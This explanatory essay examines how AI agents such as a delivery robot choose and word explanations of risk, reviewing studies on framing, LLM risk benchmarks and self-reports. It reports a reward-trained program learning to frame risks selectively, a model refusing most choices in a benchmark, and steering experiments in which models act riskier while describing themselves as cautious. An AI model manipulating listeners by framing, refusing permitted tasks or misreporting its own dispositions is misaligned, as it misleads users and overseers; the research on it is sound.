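American rules for workplace retirement plans require the plan's operator to present the investment options so that they are easy to compare. For funds without a fixed return, the operator has to give results over 1, 5 and 10 years alongside a suitable market index. Clatterbuck and colleagues would like developers of travel assistants to publish similar records, such as the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. For the delivery robot, a record could show that the cautious setting averages 15 minutes with no trips over half an hour, while the fast setting averages 13 minutes with one in ten trips taking longer than that.

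This kind of record describes the product, so it suits a tool but is harder to produce for a proxy, which behaves differently for each user. The European Union's investment rules (MiFID II) are a closer precedent for a proxy, because they require a suitability report that relates the advice to the client's attitude to risk and capacity for loss.

Capacity for loss is how much the client can afford to lose, regardless of how willing she is to take risks. The robot carrying the medical sample shows why an explanation should mention it separately from risk attitude. The robot's owner may be willing to gamble with her own time, but the sample lasts only 45 minutes. After a 20-minute first leg, a slow crossing would bring the trip to 60 minutes and spoil the sample. The explanation "I took the road because you are cautious" would then be false, and would lead her to change a setting that had nothing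 to do with the choice.

A suitability report has two limits as a model for an agent's explanations. It covers advice that the client can still reject, whereas a robot may act before anyone reads its reasons. It also justifies a recommendation, in Miller's sense, by showing that it fits the client, but need not describe how the adviser reached it. An adviser could pick a fund for the commission and then write a report that truthfully calls the fund suitable. The robot should therefore report both the risk attitude it used and how well that attitude fits its owner.

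Clatterbuck and colleagues expect trust to depend partly on how well an agent's risk attitude fits the user's. They think cautious people may distrust an agent that takes large risks, and bolder people may find a careful one frustrating. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, they argue that a trustworthy agent must be competent, respond to the fact that someone relies on it and give reliable signs of both. On this account, the same robot could be trustworthy for a customer who hates long delays and untrustworthy for one in a hurry. They offer no experiment to support these expectations, and they leave the effect of an agent's risk attitude on trust and satisfaction to further research. They also suggest that some users might be happier with an agent whose attitude differs from their own.

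## How should the agent choose and word what it says about risk?

Once an agent knows whose risk attitude to act on, it still has to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them. Baier and colleagues note that an agent making a series of decisions can treat giving an explanation as one more action, and they list when to explain among the field's open problems. Like any other action, speaking has drawbacks and an uncertain result, so the agent can decide what to mention the same way it decides which route to take.

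### When a risk is worth mentioning

Suppose there is a small chance that a locked gate will delay a parcel. For the customer, reading a message about the gate is as bad as 1 minute of delay. If the robot doesn't warn her and the gate is locked, she loses the equivalent of 30 minutes because she made no other plans. If the robot warns her, she can plan around the delay and loses only the equivalent of 1 minute.

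At a 2 per cent chance, the expected loss from silence is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes, less than the 1 minute the message takes, so a risk-neutral speaker does not mention the gate. With exponential utility and g = 0.05, the certainty equivalent of silence is a loss of 20 × ln(0.98 + 0.02 × exp(1.5)) = 1.35 minutes, more than the message takes, so a cautious speaker mentions the gate.

More generally, suppose a message causes a loss of c, and silence causes a loss of L if the delay happens. A risk-neutral speaker then mentions any risk with a probability above c/L. The exponential speaker's threshold is (exp(gc) − 1)/(exp(gL) − 1). Both thresholds rise if the customer can't fully protect herself after a warning.

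| Speaker | Threshold if a warning prevents the whole loss | Threshold if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Exponential utility, g = 0.05 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The customer's attitude should normally set the threshold for mentioning a risk, because she spends the time reading and suffers the delay. Her attitude can differ from the one used to choose the route. A company that makes its fleet risk-neutral may send the robot over the bridge, but the robot should still tell a cautious customer about a 2 per cent risk that the company would ignore. If the robot doesn't know whether her g is closer to 0 or to 0.05, the uncertainty only matters for risks between 1.5 and 3.3 per cent, because both attitudes lead to the same decision outside that range.

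The customer's tolerance for delay shouldn't alone decide the matter when the parcel is a medical sample, because a patient may bear most of the loss. The company's interests can also distort the threshold for warning. A company that has to compensate customers for unannounced delays, but not for the time they spend reading warnings, would gain by warning them about every possible delay.

The threshold applies to information that the robot volunteers. If the customer asks whether anything could delay the parcel, leaving out the gate would mislead her, however small the risk. If someone asks about the robot's route, the robot should mention any risk that determined the route, even if it falls below the threshold.

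### The cost of too many warnings

A cautious speaker can easily warn too much. Suppose a trip has ten independent risks like the gate, each with a 2 per cent chance. For the exponential speaker, silence about all ten is as bad as a certain loss of 13.5 minutes, while ten messages take 10 minutes, so it sends them all, assuming that the customer will act on every one. If she acts on only half of them, the messages still take 10 minutes and the remaining risk is as bad as losing another 6.8 minutes, so sending all ten is worse than silence. Sending them all is better only if she acts on at least three-quarters of them.

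Warnings can also lower trust without helping people decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people on the risks of using language models for health information. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four saw cards describing either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further, but the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a language model.

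Seeing the cards instead of only the disclaimer made people who knew more about AI more confident, and people who liked analytical thinking less became less confident. Lower trust may still have been an improvement, since among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood the models least trusted them most. The experiment measured what people reported, so it doesn't show whether the cards would have led them to make better decisions.

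Zhou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages work better when they include advice on how to respond. The robot should therefore also tell the customer what they can do: "The gate may be locked. If you need the parcel before noon, I can leave it at the office."

### When the robot doesn't know what the listener believes

The value of a message also depends on what the customer already believes. Telling her that the bridge is slow one time in ten helps if she thought it was never slow, but wastes her time if she crosses it every day.

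One approach to this problem in automated planning is called model reconciliation. The robot compares its model of the task with the listener's and corrects hers until its plan is the best one in both. In 2018, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati extended this to listeners whose models the robot doesn't know. The robot could work out the shortest explanation for each model the listener might have, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, notes that these explanations may contradict one another. A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the plan the best one in all of these models. If no such explanation is practical, the robot can measure an explanation's robustness, which is the total probability of the models in which it works.

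The delivery robot shows why this matters for risk. It has g = 0.05 and took the road. It considers four kinds of customer, and the table shows whether each would think the road was the right choice for this robot after hearing different explanations.

| What the customer believes | Share of customers | No explanation | Only the true chance | Only the robot's attitude | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
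| 5% chance of a slow crossing, cautious robot | 30% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10% chance, risk-neutral robot | 40% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5% chance, risk-neutral robot | 10% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 20% chance, risk-neutral robot | 20% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | | 20% | 30% | 60% | 100% |

A true statement can make things worse. The customers in the fourth row think that the robot is risk-neutral and that the bridge is slow one time in five, so they expect it to take the road. If the robot tells them only that the true chance is one in ten, the road will look like a mistake. The method also has a weakness here, because it would treat these customers as needing no explanation when they agree with the choice but are wrong about both the bridge and the robot.

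Asking first can shorten the explanation, but the question takes time too. Suppose a question and a correction each take 1 minute of the customer's time. If the robot asks first and then corrects only her false beliefs, it makes 1.3 corrections on average, so the whole exchange takes 2.3 minutes. Giving everyone both facts takes 2 minutes. The robot should therefore skip the question when it has only two facts to give, but with ten it would probably save time by asking.

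The agent also has to ask a useful question. Asking someone what she believes about a bridge is much easier than measuring her risk attitude, which even financial firms do badly. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that online investment services often used short risk questionnaires, and that some questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) represents the listener's beliefs as a probability distribution but assumes that the agent's own knowledge is certain and true. A robot's estimate of how often a bridge is slow is uncertain and may be wrong. If the customer crosses the bridge daily and thinks it is slow one time in twenty, she may be right, so the robot should ask for her evidence before correcting her.

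### The same outcomes in different words

People can reach different decisions from the same facts when the wording changes. In a classic problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. About 70 per cent of people chose the certain programme when the descriptions counted lives saved, but only about 20 per cent chose it when they counted deaths and said that 400 people would die under that programme.

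Later studies mostly confirm the effect but find it smaller. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that a replication by 36 teams found an effect 53 to 67 per cent as large as the original. Gaines asked 1,000 Americans a similar question about COVID-19 policy in 2020 and found a gap of about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Of 11 other estimates from that year, none was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the 36 teams' estimate.

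Part of the effect comes from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who will die. In a 1995 study, Anton Kühberger found that the effect disappeared when he stated both numbers. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, confirmed that incomplete descriptions matter but also found an effect with complete ones, based on only 97 people. DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*. The effect remained among the 477 who saw complete descriptions, so a speaker who states both outcomes can't assume that the wording no longer matters.

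The robot can frame its own choice in the same two ways, depending on which crossing it uses for comparison.

| Compared with | Road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| A slow crossing | Saves 25 minutes for certain | Saves 30 minutes nine times in ten, otherwise nothing |
| A fast crossing | Costs 5 extra minutes for certain | Costs nothing extra nine times in ten, otherwise 30 minutes |

The disease problem suggests that more people would accept the road with the first wording than with the second. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that framing effects change when the outcomes have low probabilities, and a slow crossing happens only one time in ten. A designer would have to test the two wordings to find out which favours the road. It would be simpler to give the total times of 10, 40 and 15 minutes, which don't present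 either route as a gain or a loss.

Language models are sensitive to wording too, which matters if the robot uses one to advise its owner. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, stating each probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The two wordings led to different advice ("yes", "no" or "uncertain") in 32.4 per cent of cases, but to opposite advice, "yes" for one and "no" for the other, in only 0.6 per cent.

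In a follow-up with three of the models, stating both probabilities cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, which is about how often a model changed its answer when it got the same wording twice. Telling the models to look past the wording only cut the rate to 22.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct, and they acknowledge that stable advice can still be bad.

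Giving a model more information doesn't reliably make it less sensitive to whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had models such as GPT-4.1 choose between a safe and a risky option. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower with loss wording than with gain wording. The gap shrank in every model that could read two cards with details about the options, but with four cards GPT-4o-mini's gap rose to 66 points, higher than the 60 points with no cards. Most of the details also counted against the risky option, so they may have made the models more cautious rather than less sensitive to wording. The paper also cites a comparison of 20 models in which conversational models were sensitive to the wording and reasoning models were not.

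### One in ten, 10 per cent or twice a month?

It is less clear how the robot should state the chance itself. McKenzie and colleagues mention that framing effects change when a problem gives the percentage of lives saved instead of the number. But that concerns the size of an outcome, so it doesn't show whether a customer understands "one crossing in ten" better than "a 10 per cent chance".

The frequency still has a practical advantage because it specifies what the robot is counting. A customer could take "a 10 per cent chance of delay today" to mean that one parcel in ten will be late, or that every parcel sent during one tenth of the day will be. "One crossing in ten takes 40 minutes" rules out the second reading.

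How large a risk seems also depends on the period it covers. A 2 per cent risk of delay seems negligible for one parcel. For someone who receives a parcel on 250 days a year, it means about five delays a year and a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. The robot should give the risk for a single trip to a customer who is waiting for one parcel, and the yearly figure to one who is deciding whether to keep the service.

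The robot should say that it is unsure of a probability when the uncertainty could change its decision. Suppose it only knows that the chance of a slow crossing is between 5 and 15 per cent. With g = 0.05, it switches from the bridge to the road at 8.2 per cent, so it would take the bridge at 5 per cent and the road at 15. Saying "about one in ten" would hide how much the choice depends on the estimate. If the range were 9 to 11 per cent, the robot would take the road throughout and could leave the range out. Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier work found that statements of uncertainty can bring people's trust closer to what a system deserves and reduce over-reliance.

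### Does advice from an AI change how much risk people take?

The most direct evidence comes from a pension experiment. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a cash bonus that depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own. Half also saw a short rationale for the recommendation.

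About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation had an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher and a standard deviation 2.1 points higher than those who saw the conservative one. The advice therefore changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their return relative to that risk.

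The rationale made no detectable difference. The pass-through rate of the recommendations was 41 per cent with it and 32 per cent without it, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 22 percentage points. The rationale also described the portfolio only in general terms, so the result is only weak evidence about explanations that state the adviser's own attitude to risk.

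Other experiments suggest that explanations can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion differed from their choice and came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it 76.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 73.3 per cent if it was wrong. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) found that the tone of an explanation can also affect decisions, especially those of older people.

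Even a bare prediction can affect what a person chooses. In two experiments with about 800 people in total, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that people had 3.39 times the odds of giving up a guaranteed reward when they believed an AI had predicted their choice. A robot that tells its owner "I expect you to accept the bridge" might therefore make her more likely to accept it.

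But an adviser that people find convincing doesn't always change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, yet donation decisions were the same in all three groups. To find out whether an explanation affects risk-taking, a designer has to look at people's choices as well as their ratings.

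### When fitting an explanation becomes manipulation

An explanation has to fit its listener to some extent. The robot may give a customer a figure in minutes and an engineer a value of g, and it may leave out what the listener already knows. These changes help the listener understand the choice, and they don't depend on whether the listener will approve of it.

Suppose instead that a company has learned which wording makes each customer accept the bridge. It tells one customer that the bridge avoids 5 extra minutes on nine trips out of ten, and another that the road would be slower on average. Both statements are true, but the company chose them for their effect and would choose different ones if it wanted customers to accept the road. Fitting an explanation to a listener becomes manipulation when the speaker chooses the wording to win agreement and the listener would not agree if she saw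 the alternative wording.

McKenzie and colleagues show that this works even on a reasonable listener because a speaker's choice of wording carries information in everyday speech. People were more likely to describe a research team by its successes, rather than its failures, when the team was strong, so a listener who hears about the successes can sensibly infer that the speaker thinks well of the team. Similarly, a customer who hears that "the bridge is fast nine times in ten" may take this as a recommendation. If the company picked the phrase because it persuades her, that apparent recommendation doesn't reflect any real opinion of the bridge.

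The intention behind the wording is hard to observe, especially in software that learns from customers' reactions. A program that gets a reward for every accepted delivery could learn to frame risks selectively even if nobody asked it to. A test should therefore look at the effect of the wording, regardless of intention.

### Trying the opposite frame

One such test is to ask whether the listener would still accept the choice if the same outcomes were framed the opposite way. Suppose the robot tells a customer that the road is certain to save 25 minutes compared with a slow crossing, and she accepts it. The robot then adds, "The road also takes 5 minutes longer than a fast crossing, and nine crossings in ten are fast. Do you still want the road?" If she does, her agreement didn't depend on the first wording.

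If she changes her mind, the wording affected her choice, but this doesn't prove that anyone manipulated her. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many people have no complete ranking of their options, so neither answer has to be a mistake. When they showed people both versions of the disease problem, 71 per cent chose the certain option in the version about lives saved and 55 per cent in the version about deaths. About 20 per cent switched. The researchers then asked how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had switched rated this 1.3 on average, and the others rated it 0.1.

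There is no agreed way to decide which of the customer's two answers is right. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for identifying risky choices that people could improve. The methods picked out different choices and differed in which risk preferences they treated as legitimate. The robot should therefore not record either answer as her risk attitude. It can give her the plain travel times and let her choose, or tell her that it will use its default.

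Asking every customer twice would add to the problem of too many messages. A company could instead test its explanations before release by showing each wording to a different group of about 200 people. The difference in acceptance between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test would show whether the wording had a large effect but could miss a small one.

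An explanation can pass the test and still be dishonest. The test doesn't detect a false probability, which looks the same in both frames, or the omission of a third route that the company would rather not mention. It also doesn't detect a false reason. For example, a company might tell a cautious customer that the robot took the road to protect her from long delays when the robot was really avoiding a bridge toll.

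## Can an agent's account of its own risk attitude be trusted?

People have to check an agent's account against other evidence, because rewording an explanation doesn't expose a false reason. For a planner, that evidence is in the code. A language model has no explicit formula to look up, and any risk attitude it has comes from billions of numbers learned in training, so researchers have to infer the attitude from its choices before they can tell whether it describes itself correctly.

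### Inferring an attitude from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most such methods assume a risk-neutral agent, so any caution ends up in the inferred reward. If the delivery robot took the road, such a method would have to infer a penalty of at least 2 minutes for using the bridge itself. It would then wrongly predict that the robot would refuse a bridge that always took 13.5 minutes.

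Lazzati and Metelli describe the agent with two functions instead. The reward r captures the task, and the utility U captures the risk attitude. Over H steps, the agent follows the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)].

Lazzati and Metelli apply U to the total partly because they expect most people to take a gamble on €150 more readily if they already have €1,000 than if they have nothing. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step problem, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had collected so far. The sample is very small, but a method that ignored past earnings would have misinterpreted those 10 people's answers.

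Even an observer who knows the reward usually can't determine the utility. Suppose a 10-minute trip has a utility of 1 and a 40-minute trip has 0. When the robot takes the road, the observer learns only that a 15-minute trip has a utility of at least 0.9. That utility is 0.918 for a robot with g = 0.05 and 0.966 for one with g = 0.1, so either robot would take the road. But if the chance of a slow crossing falls to one in twenty, the first robot takes the bridge and the second stays on the road. The same happens if that chance is unchanged but the road takes 17 minutes.

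Lazzati and Metelli prove that this problem extends beyond small examples of this kind. Two utilities can fit everything an agent does in one environment and still lead to entirely different policies once the probabilities or rewards change. Imitating the agent is risky too, because a policy that is almost perfect under one utility can be clearly worse under the other.

Watching the robot choose in new conditions narrows the estimate of its g, while watching more trips past the same fork doesn't. For example, if the robot takes the road when it takes 15 minutes and the bridge when the road takes 17, its g must be between about 0.037 and 0.062, assuming exponential utility. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who saw all the agent's best policies in every possible environment could identify its utility exactly. No real observer will see that much, but the result shows that the variety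 of environments is what matters.

They also give two algorithms. The first tests a proposed utility by calculating how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best policy under that utility, and accepts the utility if the total shortfall across environments is small. The second searches for a utility that fits the agent's behaviour. It finds the best policy under its current guess, compares that policy's return distribution with the agent's, and lowers the utility of returns that the policy produces more often than the agent does.

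The shortfall can also be a sign that an agent doesn't maximise expected utility. For example, no utility function fits the choices of the risk-weighted robot, which takes the road if it chooses in the morning but the bridge if it commits the evening before. The search would still return the best-fitting curve, so anyone who reports the curve should also report the shortfall.

### How cautious are language models?

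The research organisation Rethink Priorities used a more direct method to test nine language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, 2026). In the basic task, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15, and each choice comes up 50 times. The amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure tokens is its certainty equivalent. A model that gambles against 9 sure tokens but accepts 10, the gamble's expected value, scores about 9.5, so that score counts as risk-neutral.

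Newer models are mostly closer to risk-neutral. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In every family except Zhipu AI's GLM, the newer model chose the option with the higher average more often.

Most of the older models stated the average, usually correctly, but then gave more weight to details of the scenario, so their departures from the average weren't due to an inability to calculate it. Newer models more often reasoned from the numbers alone. When GPT models chose the option with the higher average, the share of answers whose written reasoning ignored the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not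 show what drove its choice.

Opus 5 is the main exception among the leading models. It was strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one of them, it managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a guaranteed return of 5.5 per cent a year and an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent. In a close variant of this choice, it noted that the gamble had the higher average return but took the guaranteed one, because a shortfall would harm retired teachers more than a surplus would help them.

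Some of these choices have reasons other than risk aversion. In another scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and said that it did not value independence for its own sake. An agent that doesn't want more independence has no reason to prefer the gamble's average of 45, whatever its attitude to risk. The test counts this choice as cautious because it is scored as if more were better.

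Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how much the certainty equivalent changes when only the presentation does. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models tested. Over repeated runs of the same question, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with 0.034 or less for the other three. Switching between showing the choices together and one at a time changed Opus 5's answer by 1.459 tokens and didn't change the others' at all. Mikaelson and colleagues nevertheless describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than its rivals, which contradicts their figures, since a larger spread means less stability.

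Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about independent decisions, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. They describe the refusals in one place as extreme risk aversion, but a refusal gives no certainty equivalent, and a real attitude to risk shouldn't depend on the order of the options.

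A model that looks risk-neutral in the token game may not be risk-neutral about money. In a second test, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payoff, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below that average.

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
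| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality throughout. But an investor who tried one of the four larger models with a small sum could be surprised by how cautious it was with a large sum.

A model's risk attitude can also depend on who benefits. Five of the nine models distinguished between choosing for themselves, for a person and for another AI system, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction.

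The benchmark has two limits that matter for explanations. It doesn't separate a dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money or tokens, and it uses only even odds, though an agent can be neutral at even odds and cautious at others. A robot with linear utility and a risk function for which r(0.5) = 0.5 and r(0.9) = 0.81 would look neutral in every gamble of the benchmark, but at the fork it would still score the bridge at 15.7 minutes and take the road. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

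### Does the attitude carry over to other tasks?

A model can take fewer risks because it is cautious or because it judges the danger to be greater. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, assigning priorities to patients, and dividing money between investments. Participants rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five classes from cautious to aggressive, then compared decisions made at the same level of perceived danger.

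Five of the models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Sun and colleagues treat Grok 4 as an isolated exception, but a company choosing a model can't know in advance whether it has picked another one, and six models are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

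The tasks also don't fully separate danger from risk attitude. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, when they already knew how it had gone. In the medical task, the rules penalised underestimating a patient's condition more than overestimating it, so a risk-neutral participant had reason to choose cautiously too.

A model's risk attitude can change even when its rank among other models doesn't. In the dollar test, all four models became more cautious as the stakes rose, but their order stayed much the same. Sonnet 5 was more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol at both ends of the range, but an owner who knew only that couldn't predict which sure amount either would accept.

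Agents with similar scores on a risk questionnaire can still differ in the risk attitudes inferred from their choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use. All six scored between 22.7 and 27.8, which counts as average risk tolerance. But when they fitted utility functions to the models' choices between lotteries, the best-fitting functions differed in shape and even in type.

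Wang and colleagues then tested each fitted function on choices they hadn't used for the fitting. The functions predicted 94 per cent of these choices for one model but only 60 per cent for another, where guessing between two options would get about half right. A utility curve therefore describes the second model's behaviour poorly.

A single cautious answer is even weaker evidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, whose average prize is infinite. In the version with more varied sampling, 26 of them named a finite price, and the median was $10, about as cautious as a person. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and makes the average finite. Most models now named $21, the exact average.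 The limited game can't be worth more than the original, so no consistent attitude to risk explains a higher price for it. The low first answer probably had another cause, such as the models having learned what people usually say.

### When models describe themselves

Asking a model about its risk attitude takes much less work than offering it thousands of gambles. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, who build on that work in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), report that the models described their new tendencies fairly accurately, although nothing in the conversation hinted at them.

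Plunkett and colleagues see two possible reasons. The models may have had some access to their own tendencies, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them call themselves risk-seeking. Both would produce the same true statement, but in the second case the models might keep making it even if their behaviour later changed.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded. A grounded report would change if the internal state it describes were different. To test for grounding, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, the most capable models noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the success rate is too low for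 people to rely on the models' self-reports.

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for a more detailed self-description than "risk-seeking". They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, each buying something different, such as a flat or a refrigerator. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights, which the models couldn't infer from common sense because they were random.

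The researchers then estimated the weights the models used from thousands of new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, there was almost no correlation. When the researchers also trained the models on examples of correct reports for half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

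These are preferences between features of flats and refrigerators, so they are only indirect evidence about risk. A correlation also doesn't show that the reported values are correct. If a robot always reported half its true g, its reports would correlate perfectly with the true values. But with g = 0.05 it would report 0.025, and its owner would expect it to take the bridge.

### Saying one thing and doing another

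In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether reports about risk are grounded. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity while it runs. If one internal attitude produces both a model's reports and its behavior, a direction that changes one should change the other.

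The researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games. In one, the model turns over cards for points until it stops or hits a loss, and in the other it pumps up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality in general and one about willingness to take particular risks. They built the directions from different kinds of material and counted an effect only if it was far larger than that of random directions.

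| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality types | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Making a model describe itself as bold didn't make it act boldly, and making it act boldly had little effect on how it described itself. Instructions seemed to change both. But when the researchers removed simple cues from those directions, such as a preference for large numbers, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. A bolder choice in these games means more cards or pumps, so a model that merely favours large numbers looks bold.

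The researchers also combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report. When both pushed the same way, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed one direction, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make it take more risks while reporting that it is more cautious.

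*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the source of a direction matters. In Gemma, a small open model from Google, directions based on the model's own choices between gambles changed how much risk it took, while directions from a standard method based on contrasting texts had little effect. Steering worked best at an earlier stage of the model's processing for its ratings of how risky events are than for its choices. When a model says something is dangerous, a listener may therefore learn little about whether the model will do it.

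### Can both findings be right?

Betley and colleagues' models took risks and described themselves as risk-taking, while the models in the steering experiments could do either without the other. These results may be compatible, because Betley and colleagues instilled the tendency through training, while the steering experiments altered models that had no such training. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices can strengthen an initially weak link between a model's words and its actions.

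*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests that a model already has a general internal representation of a concept such as riskiness, which it uses for many tasks. Training on risky choices may strengthen that representation, which would explain why the effect spreads to questions the training never covered. The paper also reports that adding a single trained direction could produce the same kind of spread.

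That result makes the disagreement more direct, because Kocielnik and colleagues also added single directions, but the effects didn't spread. The results may differ because the two groups found their directions in different ways. One group trained the direction until it produced the desired choices, while the other mostly took the difference between a model's average internal activity in two conditions. No experiment has yet compared both kinds of direction on the same models, games and questionnaires.

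The questionnaire and the games also measure different things. Directions derived from a model's own choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other. A model that turns over more cards in one game but doesn't inflate balloons any further in the other hasn't become more willing to take risks in general. If its answers to a questionnaire about gambling, health and sport stay the same, they may be correct. This weakens the case that such models misreport their attitudes, but the questionnaire is still a poor way to predict what they will do in the game.

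Model size may also matter. Plunkett and colleagues used commercial models, and Lindsey found the most self-knowledge in the most capable models tested, although the trend was uneven. Outside researchers usually can't steer the largest commercial models without access to their internals, so nobody knows whether what these models say can diverge from what they do as easily as in smaller models.

Researchers don't yet know whether a trained model's accurate description of its risk attitude would stay accurate if that attitude later changed. They could test this by training a model to seek risk, checking that it describes itself as risk-seeking, then steering it to be cautious and asking again. If it still described itself as risk-seeking, the training had taught it that description along with the behavior. Until someone runs that test, a correct self-report shows only that the description was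 accurate on that occasion.

### Checking a stated attitude

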